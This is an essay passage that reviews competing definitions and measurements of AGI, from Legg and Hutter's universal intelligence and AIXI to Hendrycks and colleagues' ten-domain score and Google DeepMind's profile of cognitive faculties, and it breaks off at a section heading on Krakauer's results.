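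AIXI can do terribly when the intelligence measure uses a different reference machine from AIXI's own. Suppose that AIXI's first action would be to go left. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which going left leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They then choose a reference machine for the measure that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Under that measure, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999.

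They can also leave the scale alone and change the machine that supplies AIXI's beliefs. They pick any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and give a large weight to an environment that seems normal while the agent follows that policy but stops all rewards forever once it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never learns whether the rewards would really stop. In one of their examples, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly for this reason, when it could get half of them right by guessing at random. On the original scale, an AIXI with the wrong beliefs can score almost as low as any agent can. If the score is also calculated with the changed machine, doing nothing is close to the most intelligent policy possible.

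Leaving out the weights doesn't help to rank agents. Without weights, one could call an agent optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is optimal in this sense. For any agent and any rival that acts differently, some environment rewards what the agent does and punishes what the rival does.

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they "should be considered unnatural", but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for which machines are natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but proved that this method produces no stable ranking. One could require natural machines to have a short translator to and from some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis,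 points out that somebody would then have to choose the standard.

Requiring translators to be short may not even exclude the bad cases. In the threat example, a contrived machine that makes AIXI obey whenever it expects a reward above 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

Prediction doesn't have this problem. If a program only has to predict the next symbol in a sequence, a bad choice of machine adds a limited number of errors, because the program receives the correct symbol whether or not its prediction was right. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI does better if it explores, sometimes trying actions that do not look best. Exploration would let it discover that a threat was empty, but anyone who wants to score agents still has to choose the weights.

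*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights for another reason. It endorses relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the formula. Someone could keep Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments and weight them by how often they occur in practice instead of by simplicity, but the score would then depend on whose practice was used to set the weights.

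### AGI relative to a mix of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) extends the argument from this one formula to AGI in general. Under its definition, nobody can say whether an agent is an AGI without first specifying which tasks are possible, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and how much computing power, memory, time, data and tool use the agent may have. The agent must then meet nine conditions, including succeeding at a large enough share of the tasks, learning quickly, benefiting from earlier experience and judging its own chances of success accurately.

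The budget is a departure from Legg and Hutter, who deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. They argued that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

Majumdar proves that the same agent can be an AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another, because one mix can consist entirely of a task the agent does well and the other of a task it does badly. Requiring good average performance on every possible mix would not solve the problem, because one of those mixes consists entirely of the agent's worst task, so any agent with one serious weakness would fail.

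The paper also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix can make an agent lose its status as an AGI, but the proof shows something weaker. Suppose an AGI may fail at no more than 5% of tasks. An agent that fails at 4.9% could lose its status after a tiny change, but one that fails at 1% would keep it unless somebody replaced more than about 4% of the mix with tasks it cannot do. So an agent can have a safety margin that evaluators could measure.

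Majumdar also concludes that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI, so an AI system could not reliably certify itself. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within a fixed budget. If the list of tasks is finite, an evaluator could in principle run the agent on each of them. The conclusion may still hold for infinite lists, but it would need a different proof. Some of the nine conditions are also odd. One requires that access to tools improve the agent's average performance by a fixed amount, so an agent that did every task perfectly without tools would not be an AGI.

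The basic point about relativity does not depend on these details. Majumdar concludes from it that predicting when AGI will arrive without specifying the tasks is a "category error". That seems too strong. A car's speed is also relative, but drivers don't have to add "relative to the road", because everybody assumes it. People could talk about AGI the same way if they had roughly the same tasks in mind. But OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, while other definitions refer to the mental abilities of an educated adult.

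### Whether human intelligence is general

Many people avoid choosing a mix of tasks by using humans as the example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doesn't think human intelligence is general. In December 2025, The Decoder reported that he had called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and that brains are "in fact extremely general".

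Hassabis meant that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This would make it like a Turing machine, an abstract computer with unlimited memory. Universal intelligence, by contrast, would require an agent to do well across all computable environments. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

LeCun gave a fuller account of his view in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They argue that evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to their survival. Walking feels easier to people than chess, although chess is far easier for a computer. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program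 that plays much better. In their view, people think their intelligence is general because they mostly compare themselves with one another and don't notice what none of them can do.

Carlsen's losses to computers show that even the best humans are weak at chess compared with machines, but not that human intelligence is narrow. Unlike Deep Blue, Carlsen can also cook, drive and learn a language, and Pennachin and Goertzel used "general" for this kind of range. Echolocation, another of Goldfeder and colleagues' examples, is better evidence that human range is limited, because bats do it routinely and people do it badly if at all.

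They reply to Hassabis that people are neither universal nor general in his sense. Even if a brain resembles a Turing machine, which they doubt, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

A simple calculation supports those who deny that any intelligence is fully general. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 100 switches. There are 2^100 combinations, so an arbitrary rule takes about 10^30 bits to write down, far more than all the world's computers can store. Nearly all such rules have no shorter description, so no brain or computer could learn them. By this standard, nothing that anyone could build is general. But people usually use the word less strictly, for something that covers a wide range without covering everything.

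Hassabis's definition has its own weakness. Given unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable, and nobody calls a laptop an AGI. His comparison with a Turing machine doesn't help answer the important question, which is what a system can learn with realistic resources.

Hassabis has also described AGI in more demanding terms. According to QbitAI's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), he thinks a real AGI must have the full range of human cognition and be capable of original thought. In February 2026 he proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI receives only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and has to work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Almost no human could pass this test, so if people are Hassabis's proof that general intelligence exists, the test must measure something more than generality.

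Hassabis and LeCun's argument on X was mostly about what "general" means, and they disagreed less about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI and LeCun said LLMs would not lead to it.

### Three criteria and seven rejected definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition of the field's goal must meet three criteria. It must be feasible, meaning the goal is possible at least in theory. It must be internally consistent, so a definition that claims to be general has to describe something general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

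They list seven definitions that fail, including those from OpenAI, Hassabis, Legg and Hutter, the AI researcher François Chollet, and a 2024 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

| Definition | Verdict | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Can do almost any cognitive task that people can (Hassabis) | Inconsistent | It covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
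| Acquires new skills efficiently (Chollet) | Inconsistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (credited to Morris and colleagues) | Inconsistent | It covers only tasks with economic value |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (credited to OpenAI) | Not assessable | Evaluators would need tests for an ever-growing set of tasks |
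| Performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Not feasible | No system with finite resources could do it |
| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible | No system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments |

Goldfeder and colleagues include OpenAI's definition twice, with different sources and different verdicts. The verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, because they note that a definition can fail in several ways and that they give only one. But the difference suggests that the verdicts depend partly on which fault they chose to mention.

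The four verdicts of inconsistency are objections to the name. "Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" is a consistent description unless someone calls it "general" and takes that word to mean "unlimited". If OpenAI renamed its goal G0034, as McDermott might have suggested, the inconsistency would disappear and the goal would stay the same. Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be told that this is semantics. They answer that words matter when they define a whole field's goal, and that treating humans as general has led people to aim at imitating them. The point about imitation may be true of some definitions, but OpenAI's doesn't require a system to imitate anyone.

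Legg and Hutter's measure is a scale, but Goldfeder and colleagues judge it as if it were a target. An agent can have a score without being good at everything, just as an object can have a temperature without being infinitely hot. High scores are also possible in theory. Leike and Hutter proved that, in a version of the measure where later rewards count for less, agents that a computer could run can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Such an agent could use a table to look up what AIXI would do in its first few steps. The table would be far too big to build in practice, but Goldfeder and colleagues ask only whether a goal is possible "from a theoretical perspective".

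### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues base their main argument against unlimited generality on the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem for optimisation in 1997. It concerns an algorithm's average performance across problems, so the result depends on which problems the average includes.

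In a small example, four boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a program has to predict the fourth after seeing the first three. There are 16 ways to fill the boxes. Whatever the first three contain, the fourth is 0 in one arrangement and 1 in another, so any rule for guessing is right in 8 of the 16 cases. Someone who sees three 1s and guesses 1 does no better on average than someone who guesses 0. More generally, as Majumdar explains, all learning algorithms have the same expected error when it is averaged uniformly over every possible problem.

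The uniform average assumes that what has happened so far is no evidence about what will happen next, which is not true of most things people want to predict. Suppose instead that half the time all four boxes contain the same number, with all 0s and all 1s equally likely, and the other 14 arrangements share the remaining half equally. Guessing whichever number is more common in the first three boxes is then right 5 times in 7, compared with 2 times in 7 for guessing the opposite.

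Legg and Hutter had already given this answer in 2007, when they wrote that the theorem does not apply to their measure because they "have not taken a uniform distribution over the space of environments". Real tasks also have much in common. Arithmetic is useful in accounting, cooking and physics, and LLMs that learned to predict text can also translate and write programs.

This answer requires someone to choose which problems count for more, because no algorithm is better than others in general when all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to problems that have short programs, but which problems those are depends on the reference machine. The best algorithm can change with the weights. The theorem does not rule out an intelligence that is general across the tasks people care about.

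Goldfeder and colleagues make a separate argument about resources, which they present as a restatement of the theorem. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. The argument assumes that effort spent on one task is useless for the others. Their own paper cites research finding that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, although it can hurt when they compete for a model's capacity.

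Their best evidence for specialisation is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures far more accurately than earlier methods did. They conclude that developers should build separate AIs for predicting protein structures and for folding laundry. It is reasonable to predict that a specialised system will be best at a given task, just as a heart surgeon is better at heart surgery than a general practitioner. But this does not show that a general system is impossible.

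### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). According to their abstract, an SAI could learn to do better than people "at anything important that we can do" and could also take on tasks that are beyond people. Later in the paper, they require an SAI to be able to learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, important or not, and to adapt to those tasks outside the human domain "that have utility". They propose measuring progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

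The emphasis on learning comes partly from LeCun's view of intelligence. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he suggests that current LLMs are not intelligent, because real intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not accumulated knowledge or skills.

SAI avoids one fault that Goldfeder and colleagues find in AGI. It isn't defined as general, so covering a limited set of tasks doesn't make it inconsistent. It also deals better with a system that lacks a skill today but could learn it by tomorrow.

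It does less well on the other two criteria. If finite resources make it impossible to be good at an unlimited number of tasks, they should also make it harder to learn an unlimited number quickly. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the problem by counting only tasks that are important or have utility. They leave "utility" undefined, mention economic value and agreement within society as possible meanings, and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument.

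But the choice affects the measurement. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and contract law in ten, while another takes ten hours for chess and one for contract law. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much each task counts, as with the maze and the card game. Evaluators would also have to decide how well a system must do before it has "learned" a task, and whether to measure speed in hours, examples or computing power. They would also need a constant supply of new tasks, a problem similar to the complaint against OpenAI's definition. Goldfeder and colleagues don't want to tie progress to human performance, but nobody can tell whether a system exceeds humans at a task without knowing how well humans do it.

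Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI doesn't dictate an architecture, but also that it "points toward" self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and world models, which predict the consequences of actions. LeCun has long favoured this approach. Goldfeder and colleagues are sceptical of models that generate text piece by piece, because small errors could accumulate. If each piece has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of producing 10,000 pieces without an error is about 1 in 22,000. That calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, but reasoning models can.

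If "utility" means economic value, SAI is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, with "can learn to do" in place of "can do". If it means whatever society agrees is important, SAI's definition could change from one country or decade to the next even if AI methods stayed the same.

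## AGI defined by human cognitive abilities

Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors reject human ability as the standard for AI because people can do only a small part of what is possible. The most detailed recent definition of AGI still uses that standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with 32 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities that the definition relies on.

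### Ten domains and their pass marks

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory classifies mental abilities. Psychologists developed it from people's test scores using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits, at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow it, although some psychologists dispute it.

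The theory does not determine which abilities an AI needs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from an earlier survey by McGrew, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure only the mind. They chose ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and defined AGI as a score of 100%.

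| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve algebra problems from school competitions | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just after watching it | 2 | 4 |
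| Long-term memory storage | Recall a stranger's hobby after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotating it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

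The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and evaluators can switch to better tests. Two evaluators may therefore give the same system different total scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

Many of the tasks have a pass mark. A system gets both points for science if it earns the top grade on Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take, in two of physics, chemistry and biology. Knowing more science earns no more points. The same cap applies in mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks, so a newer model that proves open conjectures would score no higher.

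The pass marks are also stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Four points depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes, and full marks require a result at or above the 90th percentile of a human population. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. Almost everybody, including most well-educated adults, would therefore fall short of 100%.

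### The change from GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from tasks that involve images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process: four in visual processing, six in auditory processing and two in working memory. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. The total does not distinguish between these different kinds of progress.

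GPT-5 scored zero on some abilities that it partly has. A system earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it exceeds 80% on each of five benchmarks, including SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 43.8% and people averaged 88.9%. GPT-5 still got no points for visual reasoning. It also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), because it made up answers to more than 30% of a set of factual questions and the limit was 5%.

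The domains are also hard to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues gave models the Raven's puzzles both as pictures and as verbal descriptions. According to Khoja and Hiscott, leading models did worse than most people on the pictures but scored 15 to 40 points higher on the descriptions, which put them ahead of most people. Some of the points that GPT-5 lost under "reasoning" therefore probably reflect weak visual perception.

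The zero for long-term memory storage has a different cause. Evaluators must test this domain in a new session with external tools switched off, and a standard LLM with fixed weights and no access to the earlier session can't retain what it learned there. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close the other gaps, but thought this one needed a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

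No one appears to have published scores for a 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 scores. AI has since improved considerably. On a composite index of benchmark results from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-4 scores 126, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 153 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162. The index combines different tests, so its scores can't be converted into a percentage of AGI. The 57% figure describes a model from August 2025 and is not a measure of the current distance to AGI.

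### How the total depends on the average

GPT-5's scores range from 0 to 10, and the choice of average determines how much a high score can make up for a low one. The ordinary mean allows full compensation. Mathematicians have a whole family of alternatives, called power means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean, which for GPT-5 is 5.7 out of 10, or 57%. With p = 1/2, the formula squares the average of the scores' square roots. For GPT-5 that average is about 2.215, so the result is 4.9, or 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product. GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, so the product is zero and the result is 0%.

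*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because a system fails at its weakest point. Its measure takes the generalized mean of a system's domain scores, M(p), and averages it over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

These figures depend on some technical choices. Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5 and replaced each zero with one-millionth of a full score to keep the formula from breaking down. The substitution raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%. Replacing zeros with one-thousandth of a full score would have raised it to about 31%, although both substitutes are close to zero. With a true zero, the coherence measure falls from 24% to about 22%.

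The measure is also very sensitive to small improvements in the worst domain. Fourati simulated raising GPT-5's score for memory storage from 0 to 3 while leaving its other scores unchanged. The ordinary mean rose from 57% to 60%, the geometric mean from 0% to 54%, and the coherence measure from 24% to about 54%. Fourati took the large increase as a sign that fixing the weakest ability matters most. But whether a domain scores zero can depend on where the pass mark is set, as with visual reasoning.

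The grouping of tasks also affects the score. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, but zero on a one-point card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. When Fourati combined the reasoning subscores with a geometric mean, the domain score fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% with all subscores weighted equally. Splitting abilities into smaller pieces will produce more zeros, and an average that heavily penalizes low scores will then give the same system a lower result.

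Fourati defends the coherence measure partly by comparing its results with scores on difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on one of them, depending on the version, which is closer to the coherence measure's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, since benchmark scores depend on how hard the questions are.

The objection that a total score can hide weak points is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. Human amnesia shows why people may disagree about whether to call such a system an AGI. Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Psychologists could reasonably call him intelligent even though an employer would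 have had good reason not to hire him for a job that required learning anything new.

The weight given to each ability is also a choice. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other tests, which might justify giving it more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain 10% because they did not know whether this holds for AI. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory of human abilities but gives half the weight to sensory and motor abilities. A system with full marks in every cognitive domain and no marks for sensory and motor abilities would therefore score 50%.

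### Google DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

An earlier scale, from the 2023 Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI* by Morris and colleagues, grades systems on performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everyone. A chess program can be superhuman at its one narrow task. The paper rated the ChatGPT of the time as general but only emerging. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the scale's requirement of "a wide range" of tasks was vague, and that the list of ten domains by Hendrycks and colleagues made it more specific.

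In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own list of ten cognitive faculties. They treat eight as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these building blocks.

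The two lists treat some abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Excluding speed would raise GPT-5's average in the 2025 scores from 57% to 60%.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system in three steps:

1. Evaluators give it many tasks for each faculty, in different formats. They keep the tasks private, so that developers cannot train on the answers, and an independent party checks the tasks and results.
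2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, which is equivalent to finishing high school in the United States.
3. Evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages with no overall score.

Burnell and colleagues say earlier work lacked robust comparisons with people, and the human sample addresses this gap. In the table by Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI gets full marks in all ten areas, and GPT-5's scores look uneven by comparison. People's abilities are uneven too, so measuring how much more uneven an AI's are requires human scores on the same tasks.

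A profile avoids the problem of choosing an average, but it does not establish when a system becomes an AGI. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. In the first, the system falls below the human median on at least one faculty and would probably struggle with some real work. In the second, it exceeds the median on all ten faculties, which they say matches the abilities of at least half the sample. In the third, it reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, which they say matches almost anyone. They do not choose any of the three as the threshold for AGI.

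"At least half the sample" is also easy to misread, because the half that a system outperforms can differ from one faculty to the next. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all of them, so nearly everyone would be better at something than a system slightly above the median on every faculty. Human abilities are correlated, so the share of people below the median on all ten is larger, though probably still well below half. A 99th-percentile threshold leaves much less room for this misreading, since no more than about one person in ten could outperform such a system on even one faculty.

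Burnell and colleagues published the framework with hypothetical sample profiles and no results for any real system. They launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties for which they thought good tests were scarcest. Evaluators cannot use the framework to measure progress towards AGI until they have such tests and have given them to enough people.

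### Whether the definitions depend on method

When assessing memory, Burnell and colleagues follow their principle of judging what a system does, not how it does it. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory because the human brain handles them differently, but Burnell and colleagues ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. A system could do so by changing its weights, by searching its own notes or by a method nobody has invented yet.

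They do not apply the principle everywhere. They write that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning, so two systems that gave identical answers could be judged differently depending on how each one reached them. Their list also includes the ability to generate internal thoughts, which they admit may be impossible to evaluate.

The list of faculties ties the definition more deeply to humans, because it describes one known example of general intelligence, the human mind. Burnell and colleagues concede that some human faculties may not matter for machines. Attention is plausibly one of these, since people need it because they can process only a little information at a time, and a machine with far more capacity might need less of it. Burnell and colleagues also expect machines to have abilities that people lack, such as perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with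 laser light, and a list of human faculties leaves these out.

They argue that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If so, the list is a reasonable guide for machines too. But they call the argument a hypothesis and say that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects practical work. For example, a machine that compensated for poor attention by reading everything twice might fail the attention tests but still do the work well.

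The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues depends more openly on method. They want to know whether a system has the same underlying abilities as people, and they try to rule out roundabout ways of getting the right answer. Yet they also award three points for generating pictures and short videos, although hardly any well-educated adult can produce a realistic video of a bear catching a fish without filming one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difference and treat the task as a proxy for imagination. A list written in 2015 seems very unlikely to have included it, so the AI methods available when they wrote the definition seem to have influenced what counted as human-level.

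The same test can also measure different things in different systems. One task used to assess AGI under this definition is to count the letter "r" in "raspberry". For people, this tests basic literacy. An LLM usually receives text in chunks of several letters, so the task largely tests whether it can recover spellings that its input format hides. A model that read individual letters might do better without being more intelligent in any other way.

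*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that comparing scores across families of models requires separate evidence that the scores mean the same thing in each. It cites a study by Jung and colleagues that ranked language models with psychological questionnaires designed for people. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism it ran in the opposite direction. Sexism and racism are attitudes, not cognitive abilities, so the result does not refute either list. But it shows that a test long used in psychology needs checking again before anyone uses it on machines, and perhaps again whenever the machines change.

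### What counts as one system

The scores also depend on what evaluators count as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues decide this test by test, allowing internet search for questions about current affairs but not for common sense, arithmetic, memory storage or hallucinations. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model may keep a whole project in its context (the text it can take into account at once) because it has no lasting memory, or look up facts because it cannot recall them reliably.

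They object that these workarounds are brittle. Long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model and do not extend to weeks of accumulated experience, and searching a database is no substitute for remembering one's own interactions. These are good reasons to expect failures, but evaluators could test for them directly, using tests that last several weeks if that is when a workaround breaks down. They don't need to forbid workarounds in advance, since people who rely on calendars and notebooks are still considered generally intelligent.

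Suppose developers give GPT-5 a notebook that lets it pass every test of memory storage, and a search tool that stops it from making up facts. Its storage score would rise from 0 to 10 and its retrieval score from 4 to 8. The total would rise from 57% to 71%, and the geometric mean from 0% to about 65%, with no change to the model's weights. The rules do not specify whether a notebook inside the harness is an external tool, so evaluators could defend either total.

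Burnell and colleagues would count such tools if they are built into the system. They argue that outsiders often don't know how a product works inside, that its parts may be impossible to separate, and that results for the bare model would be a poor guide to the product people use. The human brain also consists of specialised parts. Their approach suits agents better than testing the weights alone would.

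Tools can defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can search the internet during a history exam, the exam no longer measures what the system remembers. Burnell and colleagues offer no general solution, and ask only that the people in the comparison sample get the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer but changes what a percentile means. Most people would also do well on a history exam with a search engine, so the same score could put a system at a much lower percentile than if people took the exam without one.

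One solution is to report two results. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) separates a system's ability to think, which the human-abilities tests measure, from what it can reliably do once deployed with tools. The two can differ widely. For example, a system might answer every test question correctly but never start a task by itself. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues excludes independent action, and as Aguilera Briones notes, it does not state whether prompted performance is enough.

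The boundary becomes harder to draw when a system can call on other AI agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general ability may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not AGIs individually. If one agent got full marks in five domains and zero in the rest, and another had the opposite profile, each would score 50%. Together they would score 100% if each question went to the right agent.

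A real group of agents needs a way to recognise which agent suits each task. Many tasks also need several abilities at once. Understanding a film, for example, takes vision, hearing and memory, and agents can lose important information when they pass it to each other. Evaluators could check whether a group handles these problems by giving the whole group the tests through a single point of contact, with a fixed limit on time and computing power. If the group passed, it would satisfy a definition based only on what a system accomplishes.

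It is less clear whom a group of AI agents should be compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a single adult and explicitly rejected the combined skills of all educated people as a standard. A hospital can do more than any of its doctors, but people don't regard it as an unusually intelligent person. A team of people might be a fairer comparison for a team of agents, but a much higher standard. Giving people the same tools does not solve this problem either, because they could then consult the same AI agents, and their scores would partly measure the AI.

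## Whether AI test scores reflect one general ability

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from research on how people's scores on different tests correlate, but they did not know whether AI scores follow the same pattern. Researchers can check this because developers publish benchmark results for hundreds of models. If one ability explained most of the differences between models' scores, "general" in AGI might refer to something measurable that stays the same when methods change.

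### General intelligence in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent trend. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between two mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Spearman proposed that one quantity, general intelligence or g, explained the pattern. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores, where variance measures how much the scores differ.

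Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, from psychological g, something inside the head that would cause those correlations. Spearman thought of this cause as mental energy, and later psychologists proposed efficient nerve cells or a particular network in the brain.

Test scores can show a general factor even if no general ability causes it, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose that a mind consists of 100 small, unrelated abilities and that each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, half of what each one measures, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the real figure for people, even though this example includes no general ability. Psychologists still disagree about whether people's scores correlate because of a general ability or because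 tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis is a common way to look for a general factor. For AI models it works like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have the same average and the same spread, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores happen to vary more.
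3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that differs most from model to model. This is the first principal component. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or one could make the sum vary more just by using bigger weights.)
4. Divide the variance of this sum by the total variance of all the columns. The result is the share of the variance that the first component explains.
5. Look for another weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first component and explains as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

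If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, and there are k benchmarks, the share for the first component is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%, of the variance in standardized scores. With twelve tests and the same correlation, it explains 54%, so percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are not directly comparable. Even with five unrelated tests, it explains 20%, and chance correlations in a small sample push that figure higher.

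### Krakauer's results by period

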